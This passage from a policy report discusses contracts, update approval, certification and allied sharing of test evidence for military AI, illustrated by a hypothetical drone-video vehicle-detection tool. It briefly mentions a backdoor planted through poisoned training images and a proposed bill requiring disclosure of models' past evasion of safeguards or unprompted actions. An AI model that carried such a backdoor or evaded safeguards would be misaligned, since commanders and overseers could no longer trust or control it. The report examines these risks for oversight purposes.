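The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 recommends that teams state each performance requirement clearly, with a method of demonstrating it and a measure of acceptable performance, both in tests and in operation. For the drone-video tool, the contract could reuse the assurance case's claim that the tool detects 90 of every 100 vehicles in the stated conditions. It should also set a minimum for each kind of weather, since a tool that misses 43 of every 100 vehicles in haze can still pass on average. The contract should let the ministry choose the test video. The integrator can fairly refuse to guarantee the same figure in a war, when the enemy may repaint its tanks a week after delivery. But the integrator can guarantee the result on an agreed test and, once the tool is in service, a quick response when performance falls.

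CSIS proposes that suppliers on the ministry's fast track also provide evidence after each round of development, with more required for systems rated as higher risk. The integrator might have to show how it divided its data after the first round, give results for each kind of weather after the second, and report on attack tests before any field trial. If payment depends on this evidence, the integrator loses money when a report is missing, and the ministry learns of a gap while it can still choose another supplier. However, someone has to read the reports and be willing to delay the project over a bad one.

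Rights to model weights and data determine what the ministry can do without the supplier's permission. CSIS wants standard clauses for five kinds of material: training data, model weights, evaluation data, operational data, and configuration files. The rights can differ for each. For example, the ministry might own its drone video and all test results, hold a permanent licence to run and retrain the vehicle-marking component, and be allowed only to inspect the data vendor's images. The integrator would keep its own underlying code, which matters most to small firms that have little else to sell.

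The contract also has to cover improvements the integrator makes to the tool using the ministry's video. Under JSP 936, a model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as that data. If the integrator retrains the tool on secret footage, it cannot put the improved weights into the version it sells to a border agency. The ministry and the integrator should agree beforehand who pays to maintain two versions.

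CSIS proposes a disclosure clause in larger contracts that would make the integrator name its upstream suppliers at the award and again after any material change. The integrator would list the foundation models and other outside components in the product, and the countries where the product is hosted and run. The ministry could then see which governments' export laws might affect the tool, and it would have a claim against the integrator if the list proved false. The ministry still has no contract with the foundation model's developer, so the integrator has to obtain matching promises from that company.

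### Clauses that apply in service

An incident clause requires the supplier to tell the ministry about a theft, a break-in or a serious malfunction by a deadline. American defence contracts already contain a standard clause that gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident. The Department of War (2026) kept that clause in force in July when it suspended part of its certification scheme. But a clause on cyber incidents does not cover a malfunction that involves no intruder, such as a tool that suddenly starts labelling farm lorries as missile launchers. The contract for an AI system therefore needs its own definition of an incident, which should include faults that other customers have found in the same model.

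CSIS proposes a clause that sets a minimum period of notice before a supplier can end, withdraw or materially change a service. In June, President Trump set a stricter requirement for American agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). They must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A clause can forbid a company to do these things, but to make the company unable to do them, the government has to run the model on machines that the company cannot access.

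With escrow, the supplier deposits material with a neutral party, which releases it to the ministry if the supplier fails or refuses access. CSIS would include training data, weights and configuration files in the deposit. Engineers would also need the code, the build tools and written instructions. Once a year, someone from outside the integrator should try to build a working tool from the deposit alone and run it on the 1,000 test vehicles. Otherwise, the ministry may discover that a password or a library is missing only after the integrator has gone bankrupt and nobody is left to ask. If the weights are classified, the neutral party needs a security clearance.

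Escrow works badly for the component that drafts reports. The integrator can't deposit the foundation model because it doesn't own it, and the developer is unlikely to hand its most valuable asset to a third party for one small customer. The ministry could instead require the integrator to keep the tool working with a second language model, preferably one whose weights anyone can download, and to demonstrate the switch at every major release.

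Step-in rights let the ministry, or another company it appoints, take over a service while the supplier cannot or will not run it properly. They are useful only if someone else knows how to run the service, so CSIS recommends naming a successor in advance. Exit clauses cover a permanent change of supplier and require the old supplier to provide tools for exporting data, standard software interfaces and enough documentation to run the model elsewhere. Without these, a new supplier may need a year to rebuild connections that the old one could have documented in a week.

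JSP 936 requires ministry staff to monitor performance, but CSIS warns that this will come to depend on goodwill unless money is set aside for it. Each month, an analyst would need about 17 hours to search 200 clips for vehicles the tool missed, at five minutes a clip. The ministry can price this work and include it in the contract from the start.

The last clause sets out when someone must decide whether to retrain the tool. CSIS lists four triggers: signs of drift, incident reports from users, a significant change in the operating environment, and a change in government policy. The contract would also name the person who decides. Chance alone can produce a bad month. If the monthly sample contains 100 vehicles and the tool's true rate stays at 93 per cent, it will mark fewer than 90 in about one month out of eleven. Waiting for two bad months in a row prevents most of these false alarms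 but delays the response to a real fault.

Few of these clauses exist in standard terms for AI. In the table, the proposals are those of CSIS unless it states otherwise.

| Clause | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Performance levels | Acceptance tests are normal in defence contracts; JSP 936 recommends clear measures for AI |
| Evidence at each stage | Proposal |
| Rights to weights and data | British standard terms deal with patents, designs and technical documents; terms for weights and training data are a proposal |
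| Upstream disclosure | JSP 936 requires records of where data came from; disclosure of models and hosting is a proposal |
| Incident reporting | Standard for cyber incidents in US defence contracts; wider reporting of AI incidents is in bills before Congress |
| Notice of changes | Proposal in Britain; a presidential instruction in the United States |
| Escrow, step-in rights and exit help | Familiar from other software and outsourcing contracts; standard versions for AI are a proposal |
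| Funded monitoring | JSP 936 requires monitoring; a standard clause with its own budget is a proposal |
| Retraining triggers | Proposal |

The US General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian body that buys for many federal agencies, put a standard AI clause into effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers purchases in which a large language model handles government data, and it overrides any conflicting supplier terms. The supplier must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass most of the duties on to subcontractors that develop or run the model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of an earlier draft, such as the possible exclusion of open-source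 AI. The clause mainly protects data, so a defence ministry that copied it would still have to write its own terms on performance and escrow.

### When an update needs fresh approval

CSIS proposes separating routine updates from material changes. Retraining on new data from the same operating conditions would get a shorter approval route, while a new model architecture, a new operating domain or a change in the system's risks would need full approval. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and the official responsible for technical assurance on the programme would decide whether an update met them. The supplier should not decide, because it saves money when an update is classed as routine.

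Three updates to the drone-video tool show how this might work:

| Update | What changes | Class | What the ministry needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh pictures | The integrator retrains the vehicle-marking component on 8,000 new pictures from the same cameras, terrain and heights | Routine | A comparison of the old and new versions on the 1,000 test vehicles and on some new video |
| New language model | The developer retires the model that drafts the reports, and the integrator switches to its successor | Material | New disclosure and terms of use, full tests of the drafted reports, and a joint test of both components |
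| Link to the artillery | 200 lines of code send the marks straight to the artillery's list of targets | Material | A new risk rating, approval by whoever that rating requires, a legal review and a field trial |

The fresh pictures count as routine because of what the integrator changed, but if the comparison shows serious losses, the ministry should reject the new version or put it through the full process. The contract should also let the ministry keep the old version and go back to it.

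When the developer replaces the language model, every drafted report comes from a model that the ministry has never tested. The integrator may still argue that nothing has changed, since the analysts see the same screen. The developer also chooses the date of the change. If the integrator owes the ministry 180 days' notice but the developer owes the integrator only 60, the integrator cannot keep its promise, so the notice periods have to match throughout the supply chain.

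The link to the artillery requires the least code but creates the greatest danger. Neither model changes, so a rule that applied only to retraining would not cover it. An analyst used to check each mark before anyone acted on it, but now a false alarm could reach a gun crew in seconds. Hogan Lovells adds that public procurement law often limits how far a ministry can change a contract after awarding it. If the original contract covered only video analysis, the ministry may have to open a new competition for the link.

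Urgent security fixes need a separate rule. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws in October before the official fix was out, so a week of tests would have left systems exposed. The contract could let the ministry install such a fix after a brief check and finish the comparison within a few days, as long as the update contains nothing else. Otherwise a supplier could bundle a new model with a security patch to avoid full testing before installation.

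American policy puts heavy pressure on this process. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also set up a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Thirty days may be enough to run a new language model through thousands of stored reports if the tests are ready beforehand, but it is very short for a field trial with analysts, particularly when the testers have to start again a few months later. Hegseth accepted this trade-off, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

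### The argument over "any lawful use"

The link to the artillery might also break the supplier's terms, because many AI companies forbid certain uses. Whether those restrictions apply depends partly on how a ministry buys the product. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains the American rules in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency that buys AI as a commercial product normally starts from the supplier's standard terms. It can ask for broader rights, but the company has to agree and may charge more. The Pentagon can also use "other transactions", agreements outside the main procurement rules, in which the two sides negotiate almost everything. It used them in 2025 for deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

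In his January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic would not give up its last two restrictions, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk.

Supporters of such terms argue that elected governments should set military policy because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Emil Michael, Hegseth's under secretary, said that one private company should not control the rules of the American military (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). If three suppliers contribute to one product, each with its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also have the practical problem of knowing all three lists and guessing how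 each company interprets them.

Even a simple restriction can be hard to apply, as Hogan Lovells shows with an invented product called Raven Assist. The supplier forbids using it to select or guide lethal force, and can suspend the service after a breach. Analysts use it to sort sensor data. Later, a contractor feeds its output into another system, and the output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The customer argues that a person made the decision, while the supplier says the restriction was meant to prevent this kind of use. If the supplier then suspends the service, its interpretation of its own terms will have changed a military operation.

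One reason for limits is that a developer sees how its model fails for thousands of customers, and may know long before any ministry does that the model invents details when the input is poor. A use may also be lawful only because nobody thought to forbid it, since legislators wrote many surveillance laws before software could combine millions of harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Suppliers also have to keep their staff. Toh and Mullins recall that Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, in 2018 after thousands of employees protested.

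Concerns about reliability and moral objections support different kinds of restriction. If the integrator thinks its tool is too unreliable for targeting, it can state this as an operating condition, give its evidence and say what test result would change its mind. The ministry can check the evidence and, if it has to, use the tool outside that condition at its own risk, with a named officer responsible. No test result will remove a moral objection. The supplier should state it before signing the contract, so that the ministry can decide whether to buy elsewhere.

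A ministry should not give a supplier the right to switch the tool off in the middle of an operation. The contract could instead send a dispute to senior people on both sides within hours, keep the service running in the meantime, and let the supplier leave after the agreed notice. These terms would not satisfy a company that considers a use gravely wrong, since its product would remain in that use for months. Such a company may have to decline the contract.

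Contracts also need to define "lawful" when allies buy the same product. The three ministries that use the drone-video tool have to follow different surveillance laws and perhaps different treaties. Under JSP 936, British forces always apply the relevant British law to the AI they use abroad. A British contract should therefore define "lawful" as lawful under British and international law, since a supplier in another country may assume that its own country's law applies.

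### The deals with other companies

OpenAI announced its agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's designation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected the company's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The published wording allows "all lawful purposes" and defines the limits mostly by citing existing laws and policies, including the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract keeps these rules as they stood at signing, even if the government later relaxes them, but the extracts it has published do not settle whether this is so. The question soon mattered in practice, because Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive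 on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

After public criticism, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March that bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that the word "intentionally" could leave a large gap. If analysts search for foreign suspects and the model also produces information about Americans, the government can argue that it did not intend this.

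OpenAI has more practical control than the wording suggests. It says that it runs the models only in the cloud, decides which safety filters to apply and keeps its own security-cleared staff involved. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the published terms do not establish whether OpenAI or the government has the final decision. OpenAI could probably not keep full discretion over its filters under the June memorandum, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a system that forces depend on.

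The department had also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Testers can at least measure a refusal rate, which makes it a better contract term than a general promise of cooperation. But while commanders would not want a model to refuse a lawful order because of its maker's policy, they should want it to refuse to guess a tank's position from a blurred picture. A contract that rewards fewer refusals without distinguishing between these could encourage the developer to remove both kinds.

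In May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The department expects such deals to prevent "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*. More suppliers will help only if the department can move work between them. Hegseth's memorandum usefully orders programme managers to insist on modular designs, with enough documentation for another company to connect or replace a part without the main contractor's help.

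### Contracts as public policy

Tillipman mainly objects to using contracts at all to set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, they can amend it in private, and in practice the government decides what the contract's references to the law mean. An essay published on Lawfare argues that if one supplier insists on its restrictions, the government can buy from another, so only legislation will outlast a change of supplier or president.

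Contracts are also hard for outsiders to read. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with four AI companies. The Intercept had to sue for the documents and received them 14 months after the original contracts were signed, many of them heavily redacted. Yet the Defense Department's requirements can become rules for the whole industry without a vote in Congress, because it is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

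The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) takes the opposite view. It argues that weapons reviews assess whether forces may lawfully use a capability, whereas a buyer can influence how engineers design it. This is a good reason to put technical requirements in contracts. If a ministry wants the tool to log every mark and who approved it, the contract is the best place to require that, and Parliament doesn't need to debate such details. But the argument does little to justify using a contract to settle whether the state may search its own citizens' data.

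In its October 2026 guidance on AI purchases, the Pentagon uses contracts for both technical and political ends. Harper reports that officials received three templates: a memo for choosing how much transparency to require, instructions telling bidders which documents to submit, and wording for the contract itself. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with President Trump's principles on truthful and ideologically neutral language models is mandatory. The Pentagon recognises that a company further from the original developer will usually have less information to give.

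The format is good because bidders learn early what they must prove, and the documents become a formal part of their bids. A ministry could use the same three templates to demand error rates or data records. But neutrality is much harder to test than the number of vehicles a system misses, and a supplier could meet these principles with a model that writes very poor military reports.

A Senate bill announced the same month would put reporting duties into regulations, so that every large supplier had the same ones. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, the companies would have to:

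- tell the department about their security measures, who has access to model weights and training, and any past evasion of safeguards or unprompted action by a model;
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery;
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

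The last deadline is weak because its seven days start only when the company decides that a fault is material, and the company could take three months to decide. The regulations should define "material" in terms the department can check, such as a fault that affects a stated number of military users. The threshold would also leave out a small integrator, even if its product helps to choose targets.

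Gillibrand had introduced a related bill in June. According to PolicyRisk, it also sets deadlines of 72 hours and seven days for reporting incidents, and would require the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within a week. A proposed House amendment from the same month, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would provide only for voluntary guidance on spies and disloyal staff at AI companies. Any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

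### Remedies against a supplier the ministry needs

If a supplier breaks an ordinary contract, the customer can withhold payment, claim damages or leave. These remedies are weaker when the armed forces depend on the product. Suppose the integrator charges £2 million a year, and replacing its tool would cost £12 million and take 14 months. The integrator knows that the ministry will tolerate a lot before leaving. A court might award the ministry damages two years later, but the headquarters still needs to find tanks in the meantime.

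Even the United States has had this difficulty. Toh and Mullins write that in October, eight months after the break with Anthropic, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They add that Palantir owns the Maven targeting platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy. But he let agencies grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires the relationship to continue.

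According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready. An allied ministry has no such powers over a company abroad. If the supplier's own government orders it to stop, the contract may excuse the supplier from paying damages.

The most useful remedies are therefore ones the ministry can carry out itself while the tool keeps running. The ministry can keep a copy of the last accepted version, with a permanent licence to use it. The escrow agent can release the deposit on the ministry's written notice, without waiting for a court, and the two sides can argue about compensation afterwards. The fee can fall automatically with each missed deadline, which penalises the supplier without depriving the analysts of the tool. The notice period can match the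 time a replacement would take. With 90 days' notice and a 14-month replacement, the ministry would have no supported tool for about 11 months.

A small ministry may not get such terms, especially from the foundation model's developer. The three ministries that buy the drone-video tool would have a better chance if they negotiated together and asked for identical clauses. If the developer still refuses, they can buy the vehicle-marking component under good contract terms and have analysts ready to write the reports by hand. They should practise this for a week each year, with the language model switched off, to find out how many analysts they would need.

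## Certificates and the acceptance of an ally's evidence

The three ministries that buy the drone-video tool can share the work of checking it. Suppose a full assessment takes 20 person-months: 12 for the code, the supply chain and the integrator's records, and 8 for trials with a ministry's own drones and analysts. The three ministries would spend 60 person-months if each worked alone. If one ministry does the 12-month part, the other two each spend a month checking its work, and all three run their own trials, the total falls to 38. Britain and the United States are both short of testers, so the staff time saved may matter more than the money.

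Sharing test results can also produce stronger evidence. If three ministries each fly the tool 100 times without a freeze, each can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. With their 300 flights combined, they can be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent, provided that all three flew the same version in similar conditions. Each army also has an interest in how well its allies test, because in a joint headquarters a false mark from one army's tool can end up on another army's list of targets.

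### What a ministry has to believe first

Before a ministry relies on an ally's tests, it needs good reasons to believe that:

1. the ally tested the version that the ministry will use;
2. the testers were competent and had the access they needed;
3. they had no motive to go easy on the supplier;
4. the ally has passed on the bad results as well as the good ones;
5. the test conditions resemble the ministry's own;
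6. the ally will send a warning if it later finds a fault.

A matching digital fingerprint settles the first point. The third is awkward because the integrator's own government is best placed to inspect it but may also want it to win export orders.

Shared principles do not settle the other points either. According to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank, European governments assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would comply with the principles the allies had agreed. It argues that US policy has since shifted towards speed and away from many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. A European ministry that receives an American test report should therefore ask what the pass mark was, because a system that passed in 2026 may not have met the standard the ministry's officials remember from 2023.

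### Four ways to use an ally's work

| Arrangement | What the ministry gets | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared standard | An agreed method, such as counting marked vehicles separately for each kind of weather | Run the tests |
| Shared test results | The ally's counts, conditions and failures | Decide whether the results apply to its own use and are good enough |
| Certificate | A recognised body's statement that one version met a standard | Find out what the standard covers and decide whether that is enough |
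| Mutual recognition | An agreement to accept the ally's results or certificates | Check everything the agreement leaves out |

Test results contain the most information, but they require staff who can interpret them. A small ministry with two AI engineers may find a certificate more useful. Mutual recognition saves the most work, but it is also the most harmful option if the ally assessed the product carelessly.

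Governments find it easiest to share methods. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the Pentagon had published or was preparing versions of its responsible AI toolkit for several audiences, including foreign allies. Two ministries that ask suppliers the same questions can compare the answers, but only if they exchange them. Organisations also tend to change a common method as they use it. The UK Ministry of Defence found that some of its own organisations adapt the central AI assurance framework to their work. This makes the framework more useful to them, but another country's officials will find the results harder to compare.

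### How NATO members inspect for each other

NATO members have long inspected ordinary equipment on each other's behalf. NATO's *AQAP-2070* describes the process, called mutual government quality assurance. A ministry that buys from a company in another member state can ask that state's government to check whether the company is meeting the quality terms of the contract. The inspectors concentrate on terms that pose a risk or that the buyer's law requires them to check.

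NATO's *AQAP-4107* lets a ministry ask for this help only if it cannot satisfactorily verify quality after delivery and needs an inspection at the source to reduce a known risk. A buyer can check boots when they arrive, but a bad weld deep inside a missile is easier to find in the factory. Training records are more like the weld, because the ministry can't recover the pictures from the trained model's weights. An inspector would have to see them at the integrator's offices.

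NATO also publishes quality standards for suppliers, which bind a company when its contract names them. One covers design, development and production, another covers final inspection, and a supplement covers software. Under the final inspection standard, *AQAP-2131*, the supplier itself signs the certificate of conformity, which states that the product meets the contract. A buyer who wants independent confirmation also needs the government inspector.

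Not all members accept the agreement in full. The United States ratified it with reservations, though US defence buying rules require American agencies to follow it when they request or perform inspections (*246.406 Foreign governments*). Britain withdrew its reservation and adopted a newer edition of the software supplement, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 940 MOD Policy for Quality* (2026). Outside NATO, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has adopted the process as a military standard, as described in its *NATO Mutual Government Quality Assurance (GQA) Process* (2025).

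If the inspectors and the supplier disagree about what the contract requires, the purchasing government decides. An older text on the process from the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency gives it final authority over interpreting and enforcing the contract. The purchasing government sends its letters to the supplier about quality through the inspecting government, so that the supplier does not receive conflicting instructions.

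This division of labour would suit AI well, but the inspectors check only what the contract requires. They would not report the tool's weakness in haze unless the contract set a minimum level of performance in those conditions. They also do not check the product once it is in service, when drift occurs.

### The Common Criteria

More than 30 countries take part in an arrangement for certifying security products, such as firewalls and smart cards, under an international standard called the Common Criteria. The maker first specifies in writing which parts of the product will be evaluated, which threats they face and how they resist them. A licensed laboratory studies the design, repeats some of the maker's tests and tries to break in. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members accept. Some members, including Britain since 2019, accept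 certificates but do not issue them.

The members have limited what they accept automatically. Since 2014 they have recognised evaluations against requirements they wrote together for a type of product. For everything else, they recognise only the two lowest of seven assurance levels, because a deeper evaluation depends more on the laboratory's judgement.

The arrangement is not legally binding, so no court can make a member accept a certificate. Members negotiate over disagreements and can take them to a joint committee. They also inspect each other's national bodies periodically, which probably does more to maintain trust than the procedure for disputes. A member may decline to recognise a certificate for a system that protects classified information, an exception that covers a large part of what defence ministries buy.

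The maker also chooses what to submit for evaluation, so a certificate may not cover a feature the buyer intends to use. The criteria deal only with security, so a certificate for the drone-video tool would not cover how well it recognises vehicles.

### NATO's missing AI certificate

In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers agreed to create the Data and AI Review Board, whose first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The board met on 7 February 2023 to start work. NATO (2023) expected to complete the standard by the end of that year. It wanted the standard to turn the alliance's six AI principles into "concrete checks and balances", so that companies and institutions could make sure new projects complied with international law and NATO's values.

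The board's founding summary, which NATO also published, describes plans for a process standard, which sets out the steps a team should follow. A certificate under such a standard could show that the integrator had assessed risks and kept proper records, but not how many vehicles its tool misses. NATO's own bodies would have to comply once the standard was published, but member states could choose whether to use it, so it would not have obliged one ally to accept another's certificate.

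There is no public sign that the board finished the standard. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a presentation by one of the alliance's AI advisers (Nguyen, 2024), still described the board's task in general terms as producing standards, assessments and toolkits. Two months later, NATO's revised AI strategy still included plans to develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on 30 November 2026, has a timeline that records the start of work on the standard but not its completion. The board still exists and may have produced something for internal use, but almost three years after the deadline, there does not seem to be any such certificate for companies to apply for.

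NATO has not publicly explained the delay. One likely cause is that language models spread through governments just as the board began its work, and NATO rewrote its AI strategy in 2024 to account for them. The board also has a nominee from every member state and instructions not to unnecessarily slow the adoption of AI.

NATO has made more visible progress with test sites. By March 2024 its innovation agency, DIANA, had a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries. In 2025 six members agreed to set up a network of test ranges, and the Latvian range began its first campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026. Under a plan that leaders endorsed in 2025, NATO also intends to create "standards of approval" to help members bring new technology into service within 24 months. For now, a ministry that wants a certificate for an AI system will probably depend on national procedures. NATO's 2021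 principles allow for this, since they call for testing within defined uses through NATO or national certification.

### The European Defence Agency and AUKUS

In the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), experts from ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus and Thales offer "food for thought" rather than a certification scheme. They want evaluations that favour no product, use military standards and take place under relevant operating conditions. The agency already runs a network of more than 300 military test centres and could identify which ones can test AI.

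Common standards are further off. The agency's annex, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), lists 56 standards that bear on defence AI. Most are civilian, and half were still unpublished in May 2025, so allies that wanted to certify AI against the same standard would have had few finished ones to choose from.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has addressed this through joint trials. At a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while drones were in the air. After such an exchange, each country can test a partner's model on its own equipment, which gives it better evidence for its own purposes than a certificate would. The exchange does not commit any country to accept another's test results.

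### One tool in three ministries

Suppose the integrator's home ministry has assessed the tool and sends the complete file to its two allies. All three use Britain's five risk ratings and have received the same version of the tool.

- The home ministry watches live video of temperate farmland and rates the use as major.
- A coastal ally has the same drones and similar farmland but much more haze. It will use the tool to find clips in old exercise footage and rates this use as minor.
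- A northern ally flies thermal cameras over snowy forest and wants to send the marks straight to its artillery. It rates this use as critical.

| Evidence from the home ministry | Coastal ally | Northern ally |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the code and the build | Accept, after matching the fingerprint | Accept, but check the added code for the thermal camera and the artillery link |
| Origins of the software and training images | Accept | Accept the facts, then decide again whether the risk is tolerable |
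| Attack tests | Accept | Accept as a minimum, then try winter camouflage |
| Accuracy over farmland | Recalculate for local weather | Start again |
| Trial with analysts | Run a short trial with instructors | Run a full trial with its own analysts and gun crews |
| Legal review | Do its own | Do its own |

The evidence about code and origins carries over best from one ally to another because it concerns the product itself. If a dishonest photographer planted pictures in the training data, all three armies have the same backdoor. The allies still need to read the assumptions behind this evidence, because a proof that the video unpacker cannot crash may depend on a particular processor, which the northern ally might not use.

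The coastal ally can use some of the accuracy results if the home ministry sends the details. The ministry's tool marked 97 per cent of vehicles in clear weather but only 57 per cent in haze, and haze affected a tenth of the sample. On the coast it affects four vehicles in ten. The coastal ally can expect a rate of about 0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 57, or 81 per cent, before it flies any tests. This is good enough for finding clips. If the home ministry had sent only a certificate for "at least 90 per cent", the coastal ally would have expected far too high a rate.

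Such a calculation will not help the northern ally, because nobody has tested the tool on thermal video or in snow. The ally's ministry needs its own large sample. If the tool's true rate in those conditions is 93 per cent, the ministry would need to test it on roughly 600 vehicles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is above 90 per cent.

The ratings matter too. Evidence that satisfied the home ministry for live operations will usually be more than enough for a training school in similar conditions. The reverse is not true, because if the coastal ally had tested the tool first, it might reasonably have skipped the attack tests, and its file would be of little use to a ministry that connects the tool to guns.

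### Updates that overtake the certificate

Critics of certification point out that AI changes faster than anyone can certify it. If the integrator retrains the tool every three months and certification takes nine, the certificate will always describe a version about three releases old. Military users may want even faster updates. The European Defence Agency gives the example of a model that engineers update overnight for a mission the next day.

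The Common Criteria arrangement has a shortcut for minor changes. The maker explains what it changed, and the national body decides whether the certificate can cover the new version. This works for a change such as a new logo on a firewall's login page, but it works badly for retraining an AI model, because nobody can predict the effects of retraining from a description of the change.

Allies could certify what changes slowly, such as the integrator's build system and how it signs updates, and measure performance for each new version. Each ministry would keep a set of test video that the integrator never sees, run every new version on it and send the counts to the other two. Once the tests are ready, this might take a night. The agency recommends something similar for a single force, where an update goes through defined stages of testing in controlled conditions before it is gradually introduced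 into live missions.

This is therefore a strong objection to certificates of performance, but it gives allies a reason to exchange results more often. To test the component that drafts reports, allies would also need the foundation model's developer to keep each version unchanged for long enough.

### Failures that allies keep secret

An ally may also be unwilling to share its most useful evidence. For example, video in which the tool missed a column of tanks may reveal where a drone was, how sharp its camera is and what the army failed to notice, so a government at war has good reasons to keep it secret.

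But an ally can often share what it learned from its video without sending the video itself. "Version 4.2 misses about four vehicles in ten in haze" does not reveal a place, a date or a camera. The ally can also keep its video at home, run other ministries' versions of the tool on it and send back only the counts. NATO's quality inspections are a modest precedent for sharing bad news. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's text requires the two governments to exchange information about risks in the product and the contractor's performance, although only for the contract in question.

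Some failures will stay secret anyway. If the enemy has found a paint pattern that hides tanks from the tool, anyone who intercepts even a short warning will learn that the pattern works. The home government may also withhold a warning to protect the integrator's exports. Allies should therefore not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the tool works.

### When a certificate becomes a whitelist

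Once buyers require a certificate, a company without one cannot sell, however good its product is. This could happen in Britain, where the science and technology department is developing a route to professional certification for firms and people who check AI systems for others. The department has an £11 million fund to support the work, and the National Physical Laboratory has a new £10.5 million centre for measuring AI. CSIS recommends that, once the scheme is in place, the defence ministry accept the civilian certificates as prequalification and add requirements for military operations, law and security. The ministry has not adopted this recommendation as policy.

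The scheme would begin as a list of approved checkers. If ministry teams then asked every AI supplier for a report from one of them, it would also work as a whitelist of products. CSIS cites the precedent of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic cybersecurity. Suppliers need it for many defence contracts, so it works like a whitelist, but it does limited harm because the requirements are public and the smallest firms pay only a few hundred pounds. A serious assessment of an AI system would cost far more, and the ministry's ten largest suppliers, which already receive 39 per cent of its procurement spending, could afford it most easily.

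CSIS also proposes that the ministry hire certified checkers itself to test systems, validate models and monitor them in service. This would largely answer the objection about cost, since the ministry would pay for the assessment. It would also remove a conflict of interest, because a checker paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. The ministry would still need enough checkers to avoid a queue like the one in the American cybersecurity scheme.

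If Britain accepted only its own certificates, a foreign supplier, such as a Danish company, would need a second assessment to sell the same product there. Mutual recognition would solve this, but in March 2026 the government directed departments to give priority to British AI suppliers, which makes it more tempting to accept only British certificates.

NATO may face the same problem sooner. In July 2026 its leaders announced more than $40 billion of spending on defences against drones over five years, along with a marketplace for systems that are "NATO-tested" and compatible. NATO also launched a pilot catalogue of new products for members to consider. A busy buyer may skip local tests because a product has the label, and may not consider products that aren't listed.

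NATO and Britain could limit the danger by attaching the test conditions and results to every certificate, accepting equivalent evidence from elsewhere, and letting ministries test uncertified products themselves. If an unknown company's tool finds more tanks in the northern ally's snow than the certified tool does, that ally's ministry should be able to buy it.

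## Public accountability and military secrecy

Often only ministry staff read an ally's test report or a supplier's system card. Yet the public pays for the drone-video tool, and soldiers use it in the public's name. In the cover note to JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it has to assure Parliament, the public, and its own leaders and staff that it is adopting AI safely and responsibly. It has to do so without revealing information that would help an enemy hide from the tool.

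### Who needs to see the evidence

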